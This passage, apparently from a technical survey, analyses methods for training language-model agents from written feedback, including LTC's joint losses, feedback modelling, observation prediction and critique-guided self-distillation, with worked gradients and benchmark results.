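In one failed attempt, the coding agent leaves out `num_lines`, gets the error twice and edits the wrong file. At a 5% success rate, the average reward is −0.9. If the value estimates are accurate, the first search call has an advantage of −1 − (−0.9) = −0.1, while the first call of a successful attempt would have +1.9. After the second error, the estimate might drop to −0.98, giving the edit an advantage of only −0.02. PPO would then lower the probability of the malformed call more than that of the edit, whereas GRPO would give both the same advantage. PPO's update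 also doesn't vanish when every attempt at a task fails, at least until the value estimate for that task reaches −1.

The language-modelling term acts on the same tokens, and it raises the probability of all of them, including the malformed call. Suppose both terms average over tokens in the same way. At the first step on a batch, the gradient for one of the agent's own tokens is then

$$(\beta + \hat A)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$$

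For the malformed call, the factor is $\beta - 0.1$. If $\beta$ is above 0.1, training makes this call more likely even though the attempt failed. The error message's tokens have a factor of $\beta$, so the model also learns to predict "missing required argument" after such a call. Learning this could help it choose a better call, but the loss doesn't directly train it to do so.

The appendix describes a different loss:

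$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{LM}} + \beta\,(L_{\text{policy}} + \lambda L_{\text{value}} + L_{\text{entropy}})$$

Here $L_{\text{LM}}$ covers only those of the agent's own generations that earned a positive reward. This removes the conflict over the malformed call, but it also means that the model never trains on predicting the error message. The appendix includes other agents' text in the policy loss as well, which the main text rules out. Both descriptions survive in the published version. The factors on each token's $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ at the first step are:

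| Text | Main text | Appendix, successful attempt | Appendix, failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output | $\beta$ | 0 | 0 |
| Agent's own text | $\beta + \hat A$ | $1 + \beta \hat A$ | $\beta \hat A$ |
| Another agent's text | $\beta$ | $\beta \hat A$ | $\beta \hat A$ |

The appendix's loss is exactly reward filtering when $\beta = 0$, and a positive $\beta$ adds PPO. If this version produced the results, LTC does use the reward as an objective, but error messages affect the agent only as part of its prompt, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

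Applying the policy loss to GPT-4's text is also odd, because PPO's ratio compares the current model with its previous version, and neither generated that text. In effect, the model learns to imitate GPT-4's remarks from successful attempts and avoid those from failed ones, so a good hint becomes less likely whenever the agent fails to act on it.

$\beta$ multiplies the text term in one formula and the reward terms in the other, so a large value has opposite effects. The paper gives no value for $\beta$, and no experiment varies it. In the published version, Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that balancing the two kinds of feedback takes careful tuning, which can be difficult and slow.

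### Three communication patterns

The text in the buffer depends on who takes part in the attempt. Wang and colleagues used three arrangements.

An agent works alone in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, alternating between writing a thought and taking an action. To put an egg in a bowl, it reasons that the egg is probably in the fridge, opens the fridge, takes the egg and looks for a bowl on the countertop. The game then returns a reward of +1.

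HotpotQA and Chameleon each involve several agents. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia articles. During training, GPT-4 analyses the situation and makes suggestions, and Llama decides what to search for and when to answer. Their joint answer earns the reward if it is correct. In the tests, Llama plays both parts. Chameleon is a party game in which every player but one knows a secret word. The players give clues and vote on who doesn't know the word, while that player tries to blend in and guess it. In training, copies of the same Llama 2 model play all the roles, and each gets +1 for winning or −1 for losing.

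*Adapting LLM Agents with Universal Feedback in Communication* uses the teacher-student arrangement for GSM8k, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Llama answers a problem, and GPT-4 marks the answer and writes a better one. GPT-4 then sets a similar problem and supplies the answer used to mark Llama's second try. In the paper's example, the student overlooks that a boy got two toys from each parent. The teacher corrects the total from 7 to 9 and then asks about a girl who gives three pens to each of two friends. The training code automatically gives the teacher's corrected answer a reward of +1, on the assumption that it is right, so a mistake by GPT-4 can affect both the text and the reward.

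None of these arrangements uses text as a critique of an earlier action. If GPT-4 responded to the coding agent's error by writing "the call needs `num_lines`", LTC would train the model to write the same remark after the same failed call, not to act as if it had read the remark beforehand. To learn to include the argument on the first call, the agent would still have to sample an attempt that includes it.

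### Results against filtered fine-tuning

LTC did better than the baseline on all four tasks. The figures are percentages:

| Task | Filtered fine-tuning | LTC, one agent | LTC, several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, tasks completed | 77 | 90 | – |
| HotpotQA, exact matches | 28.2 | 31.0 | 33.2 |
| Chameleon, games won against GPT-4 | 21.9 | – | 25.0 |
| GSM8k, correct answers | 37.7 | 39.6 | 41.3 |

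The ALFWorld result is the strongest. The test set has 134 unseen environments, and the 13-point gain is about three times its standard error. Most of the gain came from two of the six task types. On "Pick 2" tasks, where the agent must find two objects and put them in the same place, success rose from 8% to 67%. On tasks where it must examine an object under a lamp, success rose from 72% to 96%. Success on cleaning tasks stayed at 91%.

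The other gains are small enough that chance could account for a good part of them. The HotpotQA test had 500 questions, so the difference between two scores near 30% has a standard error of about 3 points if the agents' errors are independent. The full gain there was 5.0 points, and going from one agent to two added 2.2. On GSM8k, with about 1,000 test problems, the standard error is about 2 points and the full gain was 3.6. With the larger Llama 2 13B model, the HotpotQA gain was smaller, at 2.0 points (33.8% to 35.8%).

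The paper doesn't report the number of Chameleon games. One trained agent played with GPT-4 players, and its winning rate was highest with five players, at 27.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the GPT-4 players' strong play, so the winning rate partly measures how well the other players play.

The paper also stresses that LTC's prompts are only 9–13% as long as prompts with worked examples. They are shorter because training stores the task in the weights, which supervised fine-tuning can do too.

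### Where the gains came from

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward term. LTC started from the baseline and trained it further on the agent's own attempts, with a reward term in the loss. The extra training, the data from the agent's own policy and the reward term could each have helped.

The training data alone could make a large difference. GPT-3's successful attempts include few examples of what happens after the agent's own mistakes, and *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning especially vulnerable to this kind of mismatch between the training data and the situations the agent encounters. The filter may also have left few examples of Pick 2, since prompted agents averaged only 24% on those tasks. A fairer baseline would have repeatedly fine-tuned the agent on its own successful attempts.

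An ablation on ALFWorld comes close to this. Wang and colleagues plotted the success rate over eight iterations for the full method, a version without PPO and a version without new interaction. The version without new interaction trained on more of the pre-collected data and showed limited improvement. When the agent trained on text from fresh interaction, its success rate quickly passed 80%, and with PPO it improved faster and further. If the language-modelling loss covered only successes, as described in the appendix, the version without PPO is the filter applied to the agent's own attempts. In that case, fresh data explains part of the gain over 77%, and PPO explains part of the rest. The paper doesn't give the final success rates of the reduced versions, and it has no such ablation for the other tasks.

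More recent results suggest that an agent can improve greatly on Pick 2 without any text loss. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld using GRPO and the reward alone. Success on Pick 2 rose from 3.2% to 64.7%, and overall success from 14.8% to 77.6%. Qwen2.5 is newer than Llama, so the scores aren't directly comparable with LTC's. But they show that reward training can teach an agent this kind of task even when it almost always fails at first.

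GPT-4's involvement makes the results on HotpotQA and GSM8k harder to interpret. An agent that trained alone gained 2.8 and 1.9 points on these tasks, and GPT-4's participation during training added 2.2 and 1.7 more. Nearly half of the total gain on each task came from adding a much stronger model, which supplied better text and, on GSM8k, the rewards as well. In Chameleon, GPT-4 appeared only in the tests. The 3.1-point gain there is the paper's only evidence that agents improve by talking to copies of themselves.

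Imitating GPT-4 can also teach a weaker model habits that don't suit it, such as answering from memory. Asked which country contains both the Atik Valide Mosque and the Valens Aqueduct, GPT-4 looked up only the mosque and relied on memory for the aqueduct. The trained Llama agent searched for both before answering "Turkey". Wang and colleagues present this as a benefit of learning through interaction rather than only from GPT-4's data. This is a single example, but a reward for correct answers could plausibly have this effect, because a model that knows less guesses correctly less often.

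Judging by the training curves, the two parts of the loss may compete. On ALFWorld, the language-modelling loss fell at first, then rose for a while as the policy and value losses decreased, and finally fell again. Wang and colleagues suggest that the decrease in the PPO losses may have caused the rise. Changes in the training data are another possible cause. As the agent starts to succeed at harder tasks, its successful attempts become more varied, and their text may be harder to predict even if the model hasn't got worse.

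### What later joint losses changed

Later researchers separated the roles of the two terms more cleanly. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained agents that work in a computer's command line. Their loss resembles the main-text version of LTC, with GRPO in place of PPO:

$$L_{\text{ECHO}} = L_{\text{GRPO}}(\text{actions}) + \lambda\,L_{\text{Env}}(\text{terminal outputs})$$

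The text term leaves out the agent's own actions, so it can't directly reward a malformed call in a failed attempt. The comparison is also better controlled than LTC's, because the GRPO and ECHO agents each train on their own attempts with the same rewards and settings, and differ only in the prediction term. On 100 held-out tasks, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 54.9% with GRPO and 63.7% with ECHO.

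Shrivastava and colleagues also tested different weights for their prediction term, $\lambda$, which LTC did not do for its own weight, $\beta$. They tried seven values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.2 and found that 0.01 to 0.05 worked. Below that range, the prediction term had too little effect. At 0.1, the agent stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, training could collapse, with the agent producing attempts whose outputs were easy to predict but useless for the task. The right value of $\beta$ may be quite different, but because the usable range of $\lambda$ was so narrow, the lack of a similar test in LTC is a serious gap.

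The form of the text loss matters too. Lu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld and compared these losses:

| Loss | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 70.0% |
| GRPO with ordinary next-token prediction of the game's replies | 68.5% |
| GRPO with modified prediction, fixed weight of 1 | 75.5% |
| GRPO with modified prediction, weight that depends on the reward | 77.9% |

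The modification replaces the usual loss of $-\log p$ for a token of probability $p$ with $1 - p$. Its gradient is close to zero for tokens that the model finds very unlikely, such as random product numbers, so training does little to make the model memorise them. The loss also ignores tokens that the model already gives more than 20% probability. The reward-dependent weight is 1 for a task on which every attempt fails and falls to 0 as the average reward approaches its maximum, so the text counts most where the reward provides the least signal. Ordinary prediction may have done badly partly because its weight could reach 1, which is 20 times the weight in ECHO.

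Adding imitation to a reward loss can also reduce the reward a model earns. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Two-Stage Training*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a plain sum of a reinforcement learning loss and a loss for imitating expert solutions. The model earned less reward than with reinforcement learning alone, or with imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Other researchers have tried to avoid this by adjusting the weight of the imitation term during training, or by adding expert solutions to the attempts that reinforcement learning trains on.

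Chen and colleagues instead use training itself to determine which imitation helps. They keep a copy of the main model that they update using only the reward. They then adjust a small add-on to the main model's weights so that training with imitation earns more reward than training without it. This improved average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks by more than three points over earlier ways of combining imitation and reward. The model imitated expert solutions from DeepSeek's R1 and answered each problem in a single response, so the experiment doesn't test an agent that learns from the text of its own interactions.

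## Training the model to predict the feedback it receives

A model can also learn from written feedback by learning to predict it. The model is given a task and its own answer, and training raises the probability it assigns to the critique that the answer received. Song and colleagues call this feedback modelling and combine it with reinforcement learning. By 2016, dialogue researchers had tried predicting a teacher's reply.

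### The loss

Let $x$ be the task, $y$ the model's answer and $c$ the critique. A prompt template $f(x,y)$ contains the task and the answer and asks for a critique. The loss is the usual cross-entropy on the critique's tokens:

$$L_{\text{FM}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid f(x,y))\big]$$

Training then maximises $J(\theta) - \lambda L_{\text{FM}}(\theta)$, where $J$ is the expected reward summed over a first answer and a revision. Song and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.2.

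Suppose all eight of the coding agent's attempts fail, and a reviewer's note on each one points out the missing `num_lines`. The rewards are equal, so they provide no gradient, but training the model to predict the notes still produces a gradient from every token. This training doesn't directly make a call with `num_lines` more likely. However, learning to identify the missing argument may also help the model write better calls, since it uses the same weights for both tasks.

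The loss treats the answer as a fixed piece of text. If $\ell_\theta(y)$ is the critique loss for answer $y$, differentiating its average over the model's own answers would give two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\ell_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Song and colleagues keep only the first. Minimising the other term would favour answers whose critiques are easy to predict, whether or not the answers are right. A model could do well at that by always giving the same wrong answer, because the critic would keep raising the same objection. Without that term, feedback modelling is plain supervised learning on the critique, and only the reward objective acts on the probability of the answer itself. (The weights that read the answer do change.)

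### What rare successes can't teach

Song and colleagues use a simplified setting to analyse why this might help. All attempts come from the starting model, even as the weights change. The policy is log-linear, meaning the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of learned features, up to a normalising constant. Each task consists of one answer and one reward.

Take any direction $u$ in which the weights could move. One attempt contributes $Z = R\,\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), u\rangle$ to the estimate of the reward gradient in that direction, and $Z$ is zero whenever the attempt fails. If the success rate is $\varepsilon$, both the mean of $Z$ and the mean of $Z^2$ therefore contain a factor of $\varepsilon$. The signal-to-noise ratio is

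$$\frac{|\mathbb{E}[Z]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Z^2]}} = \sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\frac{|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid \text{success}]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Z^2 \mid \text{success}]}} \le \sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

At a success rate of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the signal-to-noise ratio is at most 0.1. Averaging $N$ attempts multiplies it by $\sqrt{N}$, so it takes at least 100 attempts for the signal to equal the noise, and 400 for it to be twice as large. The number of attempts needed grows as $1/\varepsilon$. A baseline barely helps at such a low success rate. The experiments used batches of 32 groups of eight attempts. At a 1% success rate, on average, such a batch would contain 2.56 successes and 92% of its groups would contain none.

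The other problem, which more attempts don't solve, is that the successes may all be alike. If the coding agent succeeds only when it guesses the right file without searching, its successes contain no search calls, so even the exact reward gradient contains no information about `num_lines`. Song and colleagues define low-signal directions as those in which the squared gradients of successful attempts average less than some small $\eta$. At the start of training, the reward gradient in those directions is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{\eta}$.

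Critiques accompany failures too, so their gradient doesn't shrink with $\varepsilon$. Let $\Pi$ project the weights $w$ onto the low-signal directions, let $m$ and $C$ be the mean and covariance of the critique gradient, and let $\rho$ be the step size. After $T$ steps of feedback modelling alone,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Pi(w_T - w_0)\|^2 = \rho^2\lambda^2\big(T\,\mathrm{tr}(\Pi C \Pi) + T^2\,\|\Pi m\|^2\big)$$

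The $T^2$ term comes from steady drift, which occurs when the critic's remarks differ systematically from the ones the model expects. The $T$ term comes from a random walk. The analysis assumes both are present in the low-signal directions.

However, the formula measures how far the weights move, not whether the model improves, and Song and colleagues write, "We do not prove reward improvement here." Critiques unrelated to the answers could also move the weights. The theory explains why a signal is available when rewards are rare, but the case that the signal is useful depends on experiments.

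### Results with a much larger critic

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the critic was Qwen3-235B, which has about 30 times as many parameters. The critic read the problem and the learner's solution, then wrote up to 200 words on the mistakes and how to fix them, ending with a verdict of correct or incorrect. In training, the learner could revise its answer after reading the critique, but in the main tests it had one try and no critique.

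Song and colleagues trained on three kinds of puzzle, with 19,800 examples of each for training and 200 for testing. In Knights and Knaves, the model works out who is lying from what five people say. Binary Matrix asks for the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero, and Shortest Path asks for a route around obstacles. For mathematics, they trained on either DAPO-17K or DeepMath-103K, two problem collections, and tested on MATH500 and the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Accuracy on the first answer was:

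| Test | Starting model | GRPO, one turn | GRPO, two turns | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.567 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.636 |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.083 |
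| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.058 |

The two-turn version of GRPO is the better comparison because its prompt also includes the critiques when the model revises its answer. On Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path, including the critiques in the prompt did not improve the first answer, while training the model to predict them more than doubled accuracy. On Binary Matrix, two-turn GRPO achieved nearly all of the gain without feedback modelling.

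On Shortest Path, the model trained with one-turn GRPO got stuck answering "infeasible" to every grid. That answer is right whenever no route exists, which is probably why both versions of GRPO levelled off at about 38%. The reward didn't identify the error in the model's reasoning, but the critic's feedback identified particular moves that the model had wrongly ruled out.

The gains in mathematics are much smaller. On MATH500 after DAPO training, feedback modelling solved about 20 more problems out of 500 than one-turn GRPO. On AIME, it averaged 2.5 correct answers out of 30 after DAPO training, compared with 1.75 for one-turn GRPO. After DeepMath training, the averages were 1.75 and 1.25. These differences of less than one problem are too small to support a conclusion. On LitBench, a story-writing test scored from 1 to 10, feedback modelling reached 8.40 and one-turn GRPO 6.83. The paper's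 other method, self-distillation from revised answers, scored higher, at 8.80.

Some of the improvement may come from the critic being a stronger model rather than from the use of critiques. In one mathematics example, the learner added two numbers wrongly and the critique gave the correct sum, which was the answer to the problem. A learner trained to predict such text is also learning mathematics from the critic. It is also unclear how much the detail in the critiques matters, because Song and colleagues tried replacing them with a bare "correct" or "incorrect" only for two-turn GRPO and self-distillation.

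### Self-written critiques at test time

A model trained this way can also criticise its own answers. It writes an answer, criticises it using the critique prompt, and revises the answer based on that criticism. Song and colleagues ran this for up to five rounds on Knights and Knaves and MATH500.

They also trained the critiques with reinforcement learning, rewarding a critique when the revision that followed it was correct. On mathematics, adding this to GRPO barely changed how much the model improved over the rounds. Adding feedback modelling as well increased the improvement considerably. As with other sparse rewards, the model must happen to write a useful critique before the reward can help, whereas the external critic provides examples from the start.

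The gains levelled off after a few rounds in every version. Feedback modelling made each revision more useful but didn't increase the number of useful rounds. The external critic remained valuable. When it commented on the first answer, accuracy on MATH500 after DAPO training rose from 0.567 on the first answer to 0.771 on the second, although some of that gain came from critiques that contained the answer.

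### Predicting what the environment shows next

Every action produces an observation, so an agent has text to predict even without a critic. After the malformed search call, the next observation is "missing required argument `num_lines`". Learning to predict it teaches the agent what its action causes. A critique can also connect the bad call to the wrong edit ten steps later, or point out a better plan, but someone has to write it, and it may be wrong. Observations are accurate and nobody has to write them, but many are irrelevant to the next decision.

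*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns against any training on observations, because the model would learn to predict a search engine's output "as if it were the model's own choice". That objection applies more to training on observations through the reward term than to using a separate prediction loss. As Lu and colleagues point out, an observation comes after the action in the transcript, so predicting it can't affect the probabilities computed for that action.

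Prediction can also come before any reward training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, started from expert demonstrations. At each step, their agent tried several actions other than the expert's and recorded what happened. One version of the agent learned to predict these outcomes and then to imitate the expert. Another wrote explanations of why the expert's action was better, given the outcomes, and learned to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the success rates were:

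| Benchmark | Imitation only | With outcome prediction | With written explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| ScienceWorld (simple experiments) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that predicting outcomes works best where the environment behaves consistently, and that explanations work best where the agent fails through poor reasoning or has to satisfy several constraints. The TravelPlanner results fit this conclusion, since explanations did better on all three models they tested. Results on WebShop were mixed, with prediction ahead by 7.5 points on a smaller Llama model and explanations ahead by 6 on a Qwen model. The explanations had to be based on real outcomes. When the model explained the expert's actions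 without seeing what the alternatives led to, success on WebShop fell to 25.0%, well below plain imitation. Agents trained on outcomes or explanations also kept their lead after GRPO on the three benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues tried it.

Other methods add the prediction loss during reinforcement learning, including *TAPO* (2026) and those of Lu and colleagues and Shrivastava and colleagues. On TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks with five attempts at each, Shrivastava and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 12 times with GRPO alone and 23 times with prediction added. Their 14-billion-parameter model went from 23 successes to 48. A model first trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations gained only one success (34 to 35), perhaps because it had already learned most of what prediction would teach it about terminals.

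Fine-tuning a model only on its actions doesn't necessarily teach it how its environment will respond. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) found that this made a model worse at predicting terminal output. Training on the observations as well improved prediction, and the agent still made more varied choices in the later parts of its commands after GRPO.

The kind of observation being predicted also matters. Shrivastava and colleagues excluded warnings about badly formatted tool calls, because the model memorised them within about 60 training steps and then had nothing more to learn from them. The coding agent's missing-argument error is just as formulaic, so predicting it would probably stop helping much sooner than predicting test failures.

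They also continued training their best 8-billion-parameter agent for up to 100 steps on prediction alone, without reward. Success rose by 10.0 points on a set of Python scripting tasks and fell by 3.9 points on another set of terminal tasks. These figures are for the best checkpoint in each run, so they somewhat overstate the gains. Scripts produce tracebacks and printed values that point to the next fix, whereas the other terminal tasks often depend on files and processes that the terminal doesn't show. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) addresses this limitation by building prediction targets from what the agent needs to know for its next decision. These targets beat ordinary observation prediction by up to 6.3 points.

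### Training on the wrong observations

An agent that trains on predictions may improve for reasons unrelated to what it predicts. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), the model reasons about an action, writes down what it expects to happen, and earns a reward for matching the real outcome. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, repeated this kind of training with deliberately mismatched outcomes, taken from other steps in the same data. They also tried rewards decided by a coin flip. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld, they got these results:

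| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| Match with the true outcome | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Match with a wrong outcome | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

When the prompt listed the allowed actions, training on wrong outcomes kept 89% of the gain in single-attempt success, even though it made the model much worse at prediction. Without the list, the agent trained on true outcomes succeeded in 9.0% of attempts, while the other two agents succeeded in more than 14%. All the trained agents compared more options before acting and repeated themselves less. With the list, the share of steps that failed to execute fell from 63% to between 14% and 20%. Much of the benefit seems to have come from practice at reasoning and writing valid actions.

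The result doesn't carry over directly to the joint losses. Che and colleagues compared their agents with an untrained model, whereas Shrivastava and colleagues compared theirs with one trained with GRPO, so both models in that comparison had the general benefits of reinforcement learning. Their prediction loss also involves no written reasoning that training could improve. But the audit suggests training the model on critiques of other answers as an obvious check for feedback modelling. If accuracy on Knights and Knaves stayed near 0.88, the content of the critiques would not be the reason for the gain.

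### Explanations that the agent writes itself

*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui et al., 2026) uses neither a stronger critic nor a reward update. The agent, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, tries to fix a software bug, then uses the record of the attempt and any available test results to write an explanation of what went right or wrong. Training covers only the explanation's tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the solve rate rose from 44.2% to 49.2% after 20 updates. GRPO reached 48.0% after 40 updates, a difference of only six issues. Because the model wrote the explanations itself, a stronger critic can't account for the five-point gain.

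Light and colleagues also trained on single tasks that the starting model had failed in all 64 attempts. After 40 updates, the agent solved one of them in 1.75% of attempts and another in 3.29%. The first result is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because a model with a constant success rate of 1.75% would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time. On a third task, which the starting model had solved in two of 64 attempts, the agent's success rate rose to 12%.

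The content of the explanations did affect behaviour. When Light and colleagues asked the model to explain how it could have solved a task more directly, its later attempts used 11.7% fewer tokens than those of an agent trained with the standard prompt, even though the loss did not penalise length.

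## Revising attempts with feedback and grading the revisions with the reward

Learning to predict critiques changes a model's answers only indirectly. A more direct method lets the model revise its answer after reading the critique, then trains it to give the revised answer without the critique. The critique helps the model reach an answer it would rarely sample on its own, and the reward determines how strongly the model learns that answer.

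The revision has to read like a first attempt, because otherwise the model would learn to refer to feedback it hadn't received. Song and colleagues' revision prompt therefore tells the model to write a fresh solution without mentioning the critique or its earlier answer.

### Sampling with the critique, learning without it

Let $x_0$ be the original prompt and $y_0$ the model's first answer. The prompt $x_1$ contains both, plus the critique, and the model samples its revision $y_1$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid x_1)$. The aim is to raise $J$, the average reward of answers sampled from $\pi(\cdot \mid x_0)$, so the revision comes from the wrong distribution. As with reused data, the correction is to multiply each reward by an importance weight, the ratio of the two probabilities:

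$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_1)}\Big[\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x_0)}{\pi(y_1 \mid x_1)}R(y_1)\Big] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x_1)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x_0)}{\pi(y \mid x_1)}\,R(y) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x_0)\,R(y) = J$$

The probability under $x_1$ cancels, so the gradient is correct on average as long as every answer the model could give without the critique still has some probability when the model sees the critique.

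This works well for a single token. Suppose only the comma leads to success at the point in the search call where `num_lines` belongs, and the agent gives it 2% probability without the critique and 90% with it. Nine revisions in ten then succeed, each with a weight of 0.02/0.90, or about 0.022. The weighted rewards average 0.02 across all revisions, the agent's true success rate without the critique. This estimate is also much less noisy than ordinary sampling, where one attempt in 50 would score 1 and the rest 0.

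The weight of an answer is the product of its tokens' weights, so small differences in wording multiply. On AIME 2024, Song and colleagues found that the logarithm of the ratio averaged 0.13 per token and 142 per answer, so the two probabilities of a typical answer differ by a factor of about $10^{62}$. The standard deviation per token was 0.55. If the log ratios varied independently across the roughly 1,100 tokens per answer that these averages imply, the weights of two answers one standard deviation apart would differ by a factor of about 90 million, and a single answer could dominate a batch.

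Clipping the weights, which Song and colleagues tried in two forms, didn't make training stable. They dropped the weight instead and used the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_1)}\big[A(y_1)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0)\big]$$

where $A$ is the advantage. This is no longer an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $J$. They regard the bias as a mild price for lower variance, but much of the benefit may come from the bias itself. In the comma example, the unbiased update gives correct calls a total weight of 0.02, exactly as ordinary training would. The unweighted update gives them 0.90. The model learns the correct call in proportion to how often it makes that call with the critique, not how rarely it makes it without. The drawback is that training also pulls the model towards anything else the critique led it to write, including steps that it couldn't have justified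 from the original prompt.

### A baseline for revised answers

The obvious baseline is the one GRPO uses, the average reward of the group of revisions. But as with first attempts, a group gives no update when all its rewards are equal. If each of $N$ revisions is correct with probability $p$, the rewards are all equal with probability $p^N + (1-p)^N$. With eight revisions, that is 43% at $p = 0.9$ and 92% at $p = 0.99$. The model therefore learns from critiques less often as they get better, even if it still fails almost every time without a critique.

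Song and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the average reward of the first answers:

$$A_i = R(y_1^i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(y_0^j)$$

If one of eight first answers is correct and all eight revisions are correct, each revision gets an advantage of +0.875 instead of 0. When every revision is correct, the update disappears only if every first answer is correct too. The advantages in a group add up to $N(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$, where $\bar r_0$ and $\bar r_1$ are the average rewards before and after the critique. The total push towards the revisions is therefore proportional to the improvement in average reward, and it is negative if the critiques made the answers worse.

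Neither baseline changes the direction of the expected gradient if the update uses importance weights. Without the weights, the choice of baseline can change the direction, because the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0)$ over revisions is no longer zero. A lower baseline then makes the update more like plain imitation of the revisions.

When the baseline is zero, the update is rejection sampling applied to revised answers. This happens in Song and colleagues' method on tasks where every first answer fails, because the baseline is the average reward of the first answers. Once some first answers succeed, wrong revisions receive negative advantages, and the update is no longer rejection sampling.

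They also considered comparing each revision with its own first answer, but a single answer is a noisier reference than an average of eight. This comparison also gives no credit when both answers are correct, although the revision may still be worth learning.

The full algorithm adds the self-distillation gradient to ordinary two-turn GRPO, which trains the first answer given $x_0$ and the revision given $x_1$. This trains the model to use critiques and also to answer without them.

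### First answers and revised answers

This practice seems to have been necessary. The table shows the accuracy of first answers before the arrow and of revised answers after it. The learner, critic and tasks are the same as for feedback modelling.

| Test | Starting model | Two-turn GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 → 0.119 | 0.352 → 0.636 | 0.802 → 0.896 |
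| Binary Matrix | 0.001 → 0.001 | 0.950 → 0.978 | 0.976 → 0.989 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 → 0.034 | 0.384 → 0.836 | 0.830 → 0.892 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 0.376 → 0.583 | 0.523 → 0.692 | 0.548 → 0.725 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 0.376 → 0.583 | 0.578 → 0.741 | 0.598 → 0.765 |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 0.025 → 0.042 | 0.025 → 0.142 | 0.088 → 0.185 |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 0.025 → 0.042 | 0.050 → 0.133 | 0.058 → 0.203 |
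| LitBench | 4.20 → 5.84 | 6.41 → 8.02 | 8.80 → 9.20 |

On Binary Matrix and Shortest Path, critiques didn't help the starting model at all. It had to learn to use them before it could learn anything from its revisions.

Two-turn GRPO teaches the model to use critiques, but it gave better first answers than one-turn GRPO only on the Binary Matrix puzzle. On Shortest Path, its revised answers reached 84%, compared with 38% for its first answers. Self-distillation brought first answers nearly to the level that GRPO reached only with the critic's help.

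The gains in mathematics are small. On MATH500, self-distillation solved about 10 more of the 500 problems than the better version of GRPO after either kind of training, and feedback modelling did better still. Self-distillation came first in story writing (LitBench), where Song and colleagues suggest that a revision stays closer to what the model would have written anyway. They also tested Feedback Descent, which uses critiques to rewrite the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. It scored 8.25 on LitBench, ahead of both versions of GRPO, but only 0.055 on Knights and Knaves. A better prompt can apparently improve a story considerably without making the model better at logic.

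On Knights and Knaves and MATH500, they also varied the update. The first-answer baseline outperformed GRPO's baseline, and both outperformed rejection sampling.

### How detailed the critique has to be

Song and colleagues then replaced each critique with a single sentence telling the model whether its previous answer was correct. Self-distillation did worse on both tasks, for both first and revised answers. The change made little difference to two-turn GRPO's first answers on Knights and Knaves, which the full critiques hadn't improved either.

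So the content of the critiques matters, but this test removes both their explanations of mistakes and any solutions they give away. In one Shortest Path example, the model had declared a grid impassable, and the critique listed every cell on a route from the start to the destination, so the model only had to turn the list into moves. Testing critiques that explain the mistake without giving the route would show how much of the gain comes from the explanations.

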